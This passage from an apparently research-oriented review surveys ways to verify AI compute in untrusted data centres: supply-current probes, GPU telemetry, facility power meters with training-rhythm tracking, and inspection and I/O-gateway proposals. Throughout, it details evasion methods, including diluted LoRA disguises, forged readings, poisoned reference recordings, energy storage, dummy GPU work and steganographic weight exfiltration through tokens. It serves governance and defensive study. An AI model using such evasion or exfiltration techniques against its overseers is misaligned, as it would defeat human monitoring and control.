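| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | None on decode, one on idle | 100% flagged |
| Decode only | Flagged, but often during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Not needed to reveal the fault |
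| Forest fitted to decode, threshold set on decode and idle | All 188 episodes missed | None | 0.17% flagged, so the test reveals the fault |
| 18 training windows added to the threshold recordings | Hardest run missed | No increase | At least 99.66% flagged, so the test does not reveal the fault |
| 50 training windows added to the 680 that fit the forest | Some kinds missed | No increase | Full fine-tuning 0% flagged, LoRA 100% |

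The last row involves two ways to further train an existing model. Full fine-tuning changes all its parameters, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added ones. A test with full fine-tuning would expose that corrupted reference, but one with LoRA would not.

### Testing with known training

The tests in the last column are positive controls, in which the verifier runs known training work and checks that the monitor flags it. A monitor that fails this test is clearly broken, but one that passes may still miss hidden training, because training mixed with inference looks much more like declared work than training that has the GPU to itself. When Kimpson added the 18 windows, the threshold rose enough that the monitor missed the mixture but still flagged the openly run training.

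A more useful control would mix training with the declared inference, starting with enough training to be obvious and reducing its share until the monitor stopped flagging it. The verifier would then know roughly how much training could go unnoticed, at least when hidden in that way. Repeating the tests at unpredictable times would show whether the monitor had become less sensitive.

Positive controls can only reveal a bad reference after it has been recorded. To prevent one, Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and make sure that the operator cannot train during them. This is the same difficulty as finding a known-good circuit board, except that here the operator may control the GPU while the verifier records the reference. The verifier would need to control the software on the GPU during the recording, or check its outputs closely, because someone watching the room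 would see no difference during 90 seconds of training.

An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. The check flagged ordinary non-AI calculations and a run that performed every training step but threw away the updates. An alarm means that the work was undeclared, and the verifier still has to find out what it was. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have a legitimate explanation.

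### Classifiers that look for training

Gargiulo and Kulp took a more direct approach by building a classifier to recognise training. They also used a Rogowski coil on one H200 NVL, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It was about 97% accurate on models excluded from its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

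They then disguised training in four ways and made 680 more recordings. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth was diluted LoRA, in which brief LoRA updates interrupt long stretches of inference. The classifier detected between 48% and 88% of these recordings, because an update took up only about 1% of the window and barely affected the window's average properties.

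An extra rule raised the figure to at least 98% by looking for the dip in current during the update. It calculates

*D* = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median current),

so a dip to 32% of the usual level gives *D* = 0.68, about the median for diluted LoRA. The rule requires a dip deeper than a threshold, which was between 0.32 and 0.47 depending on the version of the classifier. The signal during the dip must also be mostly low-frequency, which helps exclude moments when the GPU is simply idle. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that none of their recordings of genuine inference or non-AI work triggered the rule, so it may raise more false alarms on unfamiliar work.

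The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. A run that would normally take 30 days would take about 42 days at the lower figure and 98 at the higher one. The longer delay would matter to a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not to an operator willing to wait.

The classifier did not transfer well to different work. Kimpson built classifiers from the same published recordings and applied them to the new ones. A version that had learned from examples of disguised training detected the hardest hidden run, but also labelled every prefill window as training. Without those examples, the classifier labelled only 2.4% of prefill windows as training but missed the hidden run completely. Kimpson's copy of the method was only 91% accurate on the original recordings, perhaps partly because of different sampling and filtering,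 so this is not quite a fair test of the original method. Still, the results suggest that a verifier should test a classifier on the operator's declared work before relying on it.

Both studies also used windows that favoured the method. Every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained at least one complete update, and Kimpson's detection rates exclude windows with only part of a training step. Large models can take much longer than five seconds per step, so many windows might contain no update. Longer windows might solve this, but neither study tested them on large training runs.

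### Disguised work and forged readings

Telemetry can also reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, some on servers with eight GPUs. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. When they trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was over 99% accurate for every model. The supply-current studies each used a single GPU, so they have no comparable result.

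Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. In the final round, the evader knew how the classifier worked and used this knowledge to mix LoRA training with inference, which reduced detection to 42.6%. After being trained on examples of that attack, the classifier detected it every time.

They describe this evader as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a forum post, argues that it should be the normal assumption, because states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector. That argument is persuasive for a treaty, but less so for a cloud company that monitors its customers with a private classifier. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret. Neither supply-current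 study tested an evader who adapted to its detector, and Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA, so the 99.9% figure does not show that current measurements are more robust than telemetry.

Disguising the work can defeat both telemetry and a current probe because it changes what the GPU does, whereas forging the readings defeats only telemetry. An operator could train a model while software on the server replayed earlier readings from permitted inference, and even a perfect classifier would then mistake the training for inference. Forgery also need not slow the training, unlike the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured.

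Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot forge readings. They say a real system would need to protect the path from the sensors to the monitoring software, sign the readings with a key in the hardware, include nonces in the signed messages, and verify that nobody had replaced the software. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project by Rahman that would avoid these problems by putting external sensors on six consumer GPUs. The sensors include microphones, a thermal camera and a Rogowski coil.

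An external meter can also reveal side effects of a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the power at the wall with the power its GPU reported. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 W during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 W under several of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. The GPU's readings did not include that extra power. The same comparison could expose crudely forged GPU readings, although differences of a few tens of watts also occurred in honest runs.

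The main practical difficulty is keeping the probe out of the operator's control. The Manifund project budgets $150 for its coil. At that price, coils for 10,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 million, not counting the equipment to digitise the signals or the people to install and guard the hardware. Some servers may also have no cable that powers only one GPU. In the GB300 trays described earlier, several GPUs share a board and probably draw power through its copper layers, so a coil around the tray's supply would measure them together. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs.

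### Checking a program piece by piece

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses telemetry to check that a known GPU program runs as expected. It inserts short marker operations before and after each part of the program. Performance counters on the GPU record events such as instructions executed and memory reads, and the markers let the software match each part with a recording from a trusted run. Comparing short parts separately prevents a delay in one from disrupting the comparison for the rest.

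The researchers tested four kinds of attack on two older or consumer GPUs, including one that skipped layers of a neural network. Average detection rates ranged from 95% to 100%, and average false-alarm rates from 2% to 9%. The false-alarm rate reached 25% for one program, because some of its parts finished before the counters could take enough readings.

Almusaddar and colleagues assume an outside attacker who cannot alter the counters. The method would suit an operator who wants to protect its own programs, but an operator under inspection could forge the counter readings. A verifier might be able to check a declared program in more detail by combining the markers with its current probe, but nobody seems to have tried this.

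### Can the current show which GPU it is?

No published study appears to show that supply current can identify an individual GPU or reveal that someone has swapped one for another of the same model. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp each used one GPU, so they could not measure how much the signal differs between GPUs. Alpay and Başaran and Tee and Happel told GPUs of the same model apart, but they used timing programs that run on the GPU.

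Two studies suggest that identification is possible. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) studied GPUs in large computing systems and note that manufacturing differences and power management make even processors of the same model perform differently. In *The Finger in the Power*, Botvinnik, Laor and colleagues used such differences to identify computers by measuring the energy that each machine's main processor used for hundreds of instructions. They picked the right server out of 123 identical ones 55% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing, and out of seven servers of another model 91% of the time. Accuracy fell over time, and correcting for temperature improved it. However, the energy readings came from the processors themselves, so an operator might be able to forge them.

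*DeMiCPU* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2019) instead used an external magnetic sensor, held over the processor of each of 30 identical laptops running the same program. It identified the laptops with 98.6% precision and recall. When the researchers swapped the processors of two laptops, each of the four combinations of laptop and processor gave a different signal, so the fingerprint came from the processor together with the circuit that powers it. If the same is true of GPUs, a verifier might detect a swapped chip as well as a swapped card, but a coil on the supply cable is further from the chip and might pick up less of the difference.

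The workload checks discard information that could help identify a GPU. Their features ignore the overall size of the current, and their coils do not measure its steady level, although both might differ between GPUs. This suits workload recognition, because a classifier should give the same answer on every GPU of the same model, but an identity check needs a fingerprint that distinguishes those GPUs from one another.

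A suitable experiment would run the same program on perhaps 30 H200s, over several weeks and at different temperatures. The researchers would then swap GPUs between servers while leaving the probes in place, as Cheng and colleagues did with processors, to see whether the fingerprint followed the GPU or stayed with the server and its coil. They would also need to include GPUs that were not in the reference.

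Without such a fingerprint, a normal signal is weak evidence that a particular GPU is present. The operator could swap in another GPU of the same model and run the same work on it. A decoy might not even need a GPU, since a device that drew current in a recorded pattern would produce the same signal in the coil. Unpredictable calculations would make such a decoy harder to build, because even if it fetched the answers from another GPU, it would have to imitate the current drawn by work it could not predict.

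A current probe also measures only the machine it is attached to. An undeclared server on its own power cable could train a model all day while every probe in the building recorded normal, declared work. Its power draw would show up only further upstream, for example at the facility's power meter, combined with that of every other machine.

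## A power meter on the whole facility

A meter on a facility's electricity supply measures the total power drawn through it by all machines, including undeclared ones. A verifier can compare this total with what the declared machines should be using, or look for the regular rise and fall in power draw that training causes in a large cluster. Comparing totals could in principle expose any undeclared machine, but only if the verifier can predict the declared load very accurately. Looking for the training pattern doesn't require that prediction, but it can only detect training, not the presence of extra machines.

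### What half a percent can hide

The power left unexplained is

*P*(unexplained) = *P*(measured) − *P*(declared machines) − *P*(cooling and other equipment).

Suppose a facility draws 100 MW and the combined uncertainty in these quantities is 0.5%, or 500 kW. That is enough to run about 360 accelerators at 1.4 kW each. If the uncertainty is 3%, the hidden load could be 3 MW, or about 2,100 accelerators.

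The figure of 1.4 kW is realistic. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The power budget was 49.2 kW for each rack of 36 GPUs, or just under 1.4 kW per GPU including its share of the rack's other parts.

The 0.5% error is an assumption, and no published study appears to report a measured error for this kind of audit. An accurate meter alone would not achieve 0.5%, because the verifier also has to know how much power the declared machines and the cooling should draw.

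### Predicting the honest load

Cooling power varies with the weather. Meta planned for 3 MW at each main switchboard, of which 2.7 MW was for computing equipment and 300 kW was for cooling and other mechanical systems. Ardestani and colleagues found that short summer peaks could exceed the planned level. If cooling is 10% of a 100 MW load and the verifier misjudges it by a fifth, the error is 2 MW, four times the assumed 500 kW.

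The computing load is harder to predict because the operator can change it. According to projections by Ardestani and colleagues, lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 W reduces its performance by only about 5%. In a facility with 50,000 such GPUs, that would free 10 MW, enough to run about 7,100 undeclared accelerators without changing the facility's total power draw. A low limit isn't suspicious in itself, since Meta chose limits of around 1,000 W to fit more GPUs into the same power budget.

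Even with a perfect meter and a single GPU, an operator has a lot of room to hide work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy cost of a calculation varies on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers involved, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. If the declared work happens to be cheap, the verifier still has to allow for the possibility that it was expensive, and the operator can spend the difference on something else. The number of hidden operations is at most

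*C*(hidden) = [(*r*(high) − *r*(low)) × *C*(declared) + Δ*E*₀] ÷ *r*(hidden).

Here *C* is a number of operations, *r* is the energy per operation, and Δ*E*₀ is the uncertainty in the energy the card uses regardless of how much it calculates. Hidden work on a declared GPU must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

With both limits, the worst case was 1.16 machines' worth of hidden work, where one machine's worth is what the A100 could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 can process twice as fast. This bound assumes that every condition favours the operator at once. When Kimpson and colleagues built an actual schedule that used no more energy than an honest one, it hid 0.41 machines' worth.

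The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware at the same clock speed, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about what the hidden work is and how much power an active card needs. But the verifier currently can't read the clock speed without trusting the operator, and without knowing it, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. A verifier might therefore be able to convert a facility's energy use into a reasonable estimate of its computation, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested, if the operator is honest, but not if the operator chooses the work to mislead the verifier.

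Kimpson and colleagues did not extend the bound to a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of GPUs. An undeclared machine brings its own computing capacity, so its work would not have to fit into the declared machines' free time, but it would need some power just to be switched on.

Differences between individual GPUs are a smaller problem. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. Random differences nearly cancel across 50,000 GPUs, but a consistent difference remains if the verifier's reference GPUs all run cooler than the operator's or come from a more efficient batch.

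### Smaller meters, idle tests and other cables

Meters closer to the racks measure the computers' power separately from the cooling and make undeclared machines harder to hide. In Meta's data centre, each of the lowest-level power panels can supply up to 197.5 kW. An uncertainty of 3% on one panel is about 6 kW, or four accelerators. A single rack of undeclared machines would therefore stand out, and an operator with 2,100 undeclared accelerators would have to spread them over about 500 panels.

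The verifier would need its own meters. Racks already report their power draw, but Ardestani and colleagues found these readings consistently too high when they compared them with an oscilloscope and the panel sensors. If the verifier subtracted inflated rack readings from the facility total, the excess would hide some of the power used by undeclared machines. The operator could also falsify the readings.

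The verifier could also order the operator to stop all declared work for a few minutes, then measure how much power the facility still draws. This removes the uncertainty about how much power the work uses, but not about how much the idle GPUs draw. The A100 drew between 63 and 96 W without any work, depending on whether it was cold, ready to start or had just finished a heavy job. Across 50,000 GPUs, that 33 W difference is about 1.7 MW, enough for nearly 1,200 accelerators. Letting the GPUs settle into an agreed state would reduce this uncertainty, and switching them off would eliminate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a complete shutdown can be very costly if the systems provide valuable services. Stopping for ten minutes a day would lose 0.7% of the facility's computing time, plus the time needed to restart.

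An operator can defeat the idle test by pausing the undeclared machines too. The test still gives the verifier a better estimate of the fixed loads, such as pumps, lights and network switches, but once the declared work resumes, the verifier is again uncertain how much power it uses.

These measurements miss any power that arrives through an unmetered cable. The Meta site has 60 main switchboards, with three in each hall and four halls in each of its five buildings. One unmetered switchboard could supply 2.7 MW of computing equipment, or about 1,900 accelerators. A verifier therefore has to trace every feed into the buildings, including those from generators. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers off-grid generation a relatively simple way to conceal a facility of any size, and notes that monitoring from outside depends on the electricity supplier's cooperation.

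An outside observer also can't tell much about a load's purpose from its size, since a 10 MW data centre can draw as much power as a paper mill or a large hospital campus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes inspecting sites in person when their power draw is anomalous. This is a more realistic use of a facility's total power draw than counting machines, and it resembles the search for hidden cryptocurrency miners described earlier.

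### The rhythm of a training run

When thousands of GPUs train one model, they calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100 at 700 W when busy and about 100 W when idle. If 100,000 H100s switched between these levels together, the load would change by 66.7 MW, including power supply losses.

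Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find this rhythm in a facility's total power. They had no recordings from a real multi-GPU facility, so they simulated them. To simulate AI training, they adapted a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), whose *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* studies disturbances on the electricity grid. In the model, the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The calculation phase fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during communication.

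In each simulated facility, one main job had 90% of the peak power allocation, and the rest went to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The task was to tell whether the main job was training or inference. Simulated inference produced large power fluctuations with no steady rhythm.

The steps in a real training run vary in length. Each step ends only when the slowest GPU finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency loses the signal when the step length drifts.

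### Following a line that moves

The detector by Kimpson and colleagues instead follows the peak from one moment to the next. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and calculates the strength *S* of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. It then compares each strength with the median for that frame:

*L* = ln(*S* ÷ *S*(median)).

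A path through the recording picks one frequency in each frame. The score is that of the best path:

*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × max [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|],

where *N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame *j*, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz, and *λ* is 1. In words, the detector adds up how far the chosen frequencies stand above the median, subtracts one point for every step the path moves between frames, and divides by the number of frames.

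A fluctuation 20 times as strong as the median adds about 3 points, so it is worth following even if its frequency moves two steps. Random noise also has peaks, but their frequencies are unrelated, so a path that jumped between them would lose most of the points it gained. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best path without trying every combination. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

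At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Viterbi tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A conventional search for a fixed peak detected 98% of runs without drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test never detected more than 3% of runs.

The 1% rate comes from 200 simulated recordings of permitted work, two of which exceeded the threshold, so even in the simulation the true rate could be about 3%.

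The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, because averaging over that long largely cancels the highs and lows. At two readings a second, the fastest rhythms show up at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still find them. A meter that filters out these false frequencies would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

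These requirements are modest, but existing monitoring may not meet them. In Meta's data centre, the power supplies average their readings over one second, and the central system reads even critical equipment no more than once every three seconds.

The range of frequencies may be a bigger limitation. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measured power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds. A run with a five-second cycle has a fundamental frequency of 0.2 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searches, although sharp changes in power might leave weaker traces at higher frequencies. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

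### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knows exactly how the detector works. They simulated eight ways to disguise the main training run, each at several strengths. The table groups them by what they change, and lists work per cycle separately because changing it was the only effective disguise.

| What the operator changes | Strategies tested | Most five-minute windows hidden | Cost |
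|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of cycles | Random idle time, a drifting rhythm, shifted cycle boundaries | 24%, with random idle time | 159% more running time for that result |
| Amount of work per cycle | Strongly uneven amounts | 55%, or 73% in a second version | No slowdown, but 93–267% more compute to learn as much |
| Frequency | Another rhythm within the searched range | None | Not measured |
| Shape of the swings | Gentler changes between phases, or a higher low phase | None | Not measured for gentler changes |
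| Mixture of jobs | A smaller share for the main run | None, even at a 20% share | Not measured |

Varying the work per cycle keeps the GPUs busy, so they process data as quickly as before. But a model normally updates its parameters after each fixed-size batch of data, and if the operator makes some batches very large, each example in them contributes less to the model's progress.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra data this hiding requires by training a language model with 30 million parameters. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more data to reach the same result. The version that hid 73% needed 93% more, or 81% after they adjusted the training settings in the operator's favour. With 93% more data, a 30-day run would take about 58 days on the same hardware.

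The overhead of hiding training could be quite different for a large model. It depends on how big a batch can get before adding more data to it stops helping much. For different values of that size, the researchers' formula estimates an overhead of 53% to 184% for the first version. If large models tolerate bigger batches, hiding their training would add less overhead.

### Three false alarms a day

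A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a facility that never trains a large model would cause about three alarms a day. If the windows were independent, it would have a 94% chance of causing at least one each day, so a single alarm is very weak evidence that a facility is training a large model.

Many alarms in a day are stronger evidence than a few. Against the best disguise, the tracker flags 27% of windows on average, so a day of training produces about 78 alarms instead of three. But the rate varies widely between runs. With that disguise, training with a rhythm between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz triggered an alarm in only 1–7% of windows, or 3 to 20 a day.

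Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all the windows. For each one, they calculated *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 windows of permitted work that scored at least as high, and converted it into

*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

They multiplied these values together as the day went on and raised an alarm if the product exceeded 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and a completely ordinary one with *p* = 1 halves it. Three windows in a row with *p* = 0.001 would trigger an alarm. If the windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

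Against the disguise that hid 55% of windows, this test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the disguise that hid 73%, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not catch most of the remaining runs, because the product did not tend to grow for 25 of the 200 runs. In those 25, the operator could expect to train for months without an alarm if the rhythm stayed the same.

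As with the repeated checks described earlier, the guarantee fails if one innocent cause, such as a cooling pump with a regular cycle, affects many windows in a row.

### Storage and dummy work

An operator can also hide the rhythm by placing energy storage between the GPUs and the meter. The storage charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they calculate, so the load at the meter stays nearly constant. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they acknowledge that enough storage would erase the signal.

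If a 100 MW load falls by 30 MW for a third of every second, flattening it takes only about 6.7 megajoules, or less than 2 kWh. The electronics are the expensive part, because they have to handle tens of megawatts and reverse the flow of power every cycle.

A verifier could hardly treat power-smoothing equipment as evidence of cheating, because some operators will want it anyway, since large power swings can disturb the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) discusses recommendations that would limit these swings as a condition of connecting to the grid. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a 10 kW prototype that smooths a rack's power with filters and energy storage, without changing the training software. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes rack-level storage as technically mature.

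Partial smoothing may not hide training. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type of battery system can compensate for only 40–60% of the fluctuations in training load. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, filtering out half of the signal around one frequency reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Filtering out at least 90% of the signal near 1 Hz reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

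If the store serves a whole building, the verifier can put a second meter between it and the GPUs. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If every rack has its own store, the verifier needs a meter inside each rack, or about 700 meters for a 100 MW facility of the 142 kW racks described earlier.

Moving the meter does not help if the GPUs themselves draw steady power. Ardestani and colleagues wrote a program that runs dummy calculations on GPUs while they wait for data. These calculations can draw up to 800 W per GPU, and the program slowed the main training job by less than 3%. The team reports that it completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. In the simulations, raising the low phase of each cycle did not defeat the tracker, but nobody appears to have tested the tracker on power recordings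 from Meta's program, so it is unclear whether a weak rhythm remains. Dummy work also complicates the accounting, because a verifier cannot tell it apart from undeclared useful work using total power alone.

### Other loads and small clusters

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, but some workloads other than training have one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads, including a repetitive scientific calculation, regular bursts of inference, and a power controller that switches back and forth. They gave the recordings to three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score. All three labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

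At least one such signal exists in real hardware. A single A100's power management made its power draw fluctuate at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. These fluctuations should partly cancel across many GPUs, because the controllers are not synchronised. A verifier could also record the frequencies of a facility's harmless fluctuations and ignore them, but an operator who knew those frequencies could make the training's power draw fluctuate at one of them.

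The threshold depends on what permitted work looks like, and the simulation represented inference with the researchers' own model, which they had not compared with measurements. At a real facility, the verifier would have to set the threshold from recordings of permitted work. An operator could corrupt those recordings, as in the experiment with a current probe on one GPU.

Even a perfect tracker would not count machines. An undeclared cluster that only ran inference would add no steady rhythm for it to detect, and an alarm could come from declared machines doing undeclared work. A small undeclared cluster could also train a model without setting off an alarm. Each of the four small training runs in the simulation had 1.25% of the peak power allocation, and Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that these runs counted as permitted background. In a 100 MW facility, that share would be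 about 1.25 MW, enough power for nearly 900 accelerators at 1.4 kW each.

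## Proposals for inspecting an untrusted data centre

A facility power meter can miss a small undeclared cluster, so most proposals for inspecting an untrusted operator combine several checks, including sensors, cameras, chip records and network monitoring. The proposals differ mainly in what the verifier must trust. Much of the equipment exists only as a design, and nobody seems to have tested any combination of these checks against a hidden rack in a working data centre.

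### Sensors, taps and sampled chips

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff and intelligence agencies. The attached devices are meant to avoid relying on the operator's chips, whose security features have a mixed record and are hard to fix after manufacture.

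Some of these devices are sensors for compute accounting, which compares the computing time a cluster used with the time its declared work should have needed. A power meter on each server can show how many hours its chips were active. The number of chip-hours that the declared work explains is

declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, so the verifier's estimate matters a great deal. If the verifier assumes 50% and the operator's engineers reach 55%, the declared work needs only 91% of the hours. On 10,000 chips, the remainder is equivalent to about 900 chips working full time on something else. If the verifier assumes too high a figure, an honest operator cannot account for all its hours. Comparing each chip's power pattern with the pattern expected from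 its declared work might help, but Baker and colleagues accept that an operator may be able to squeeze the work into fewer hours and keep the same pattern.

The verifier would also check that the declared work is real by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it on trusted computers and comparing the results. Researchers have done only limited experiments on whether this can catch carefully faked records.

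Network taps are devices that copy data passing between machines. They record some of the data a cluster handled, which power readings reveal little about. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but engineers would have to modify some of the fastest and most proprietary connections in the cluster. Baker and colleagues also call it "an unsolved problem" to show from the captured data that a cluster ran only its declared work.

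Sensors and taps monitor machines that the verifier already knows about. To find missing chips, Baker and colleagues suggest following a random sample from manufacture to destruction and checking where each chip is and who owns it. As with the replica servers, 459 checks give a 99% chance of noticing that 1% are missing. If only the 72 GPUs in a single rack were missing from a million registered chips, the verifier would have to check about 64,000 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works best for the large diversions that Baker and colleagues want to detect, and it cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered. They expect that operators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until there is substantial further research.

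### Inspectors at the gate

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rely more on human inspectors, who would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. They rate counting chips by unique identifier as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. They also rate perimeter and portal monitoring, which means checking what passes through a site's fence and gates, as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. Their precedent is START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

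These rough estimates assume strong political support, but they are still much more optimistic than the outlook for network taps. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This requires the operator to let inspectors in. The cameras they propose are mainly meant to stop chips from leaving, so a verifier looking for undeclared machines would have to check arrivals just as carefully.

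In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include checks by devices outside the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into controlling monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less hardware.

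Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility a tenth of that size may use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. They also cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for, which would be enough to fill nearly 14,000 racks of 72 chips each.

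This scheme does not deal well with an undeclared rack inside a declared data centre. Satellites do not help, because the building is already known to contain computers. The inspectors who monitor the declared chips have no record of the extra ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, cutting power to the whole facility from one point, would not stop a rack that had its own generator.

### Attestation for a whole building

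*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from individual chips to an entire data centre. The system would combine attestation reports from processors, GPUs and network chips with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and door controls whose operation they can verify. A customer or regulator could then check remotely what the building contains and what is running in it.

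This would need fewer visits than inspection by hand, but the verifier would have to trust the chip makers' keys. The memory-bus attacks described earlier show how an operator with physical access can copy some of these keys. An undeclared rack would sign nothing, so only the cameras and door records could reveal it. Aarne says both the technology and precise standards for it still need work.

A data centre can be very secure without being verifiable by an outsider. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design that uses strict partitions and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, to protect the operator's AI models from foreign governments. A verifier who distrusts the operator would need separate evidence that the diodes are in place and that no other cable bypasses them.

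### A record of everything that enters and leaves

A data centre that serves customers has to receive requests and send answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that records this traffic without showing it to the verifier.

The gateway sits between the cluster and the outside world. It computes a cryptographic hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility. A computer there repeats the declared work and checks that the output matches. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

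An operator could try to hide messages in anything the hash does not cover, such as a packet's timing or the random numbers in its header. The gateway therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and replaces the random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the replacements, each commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, give both sides a copy of the signals so that each can check the other's equipment, and the design therefore needs no processor that both sides trust.

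The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Small rounding differences make the answers hard to reproduce exactly, so the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one). If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would shrink the leak. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet validated the gateway experimentally.

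They leave the search for undeclared machines to others and assume that every outside connection passes through the gateway. An undeclared rack with its own 100-gigabit-per-second fibre could send out the same model in 80 seconds, and every hash would still match.

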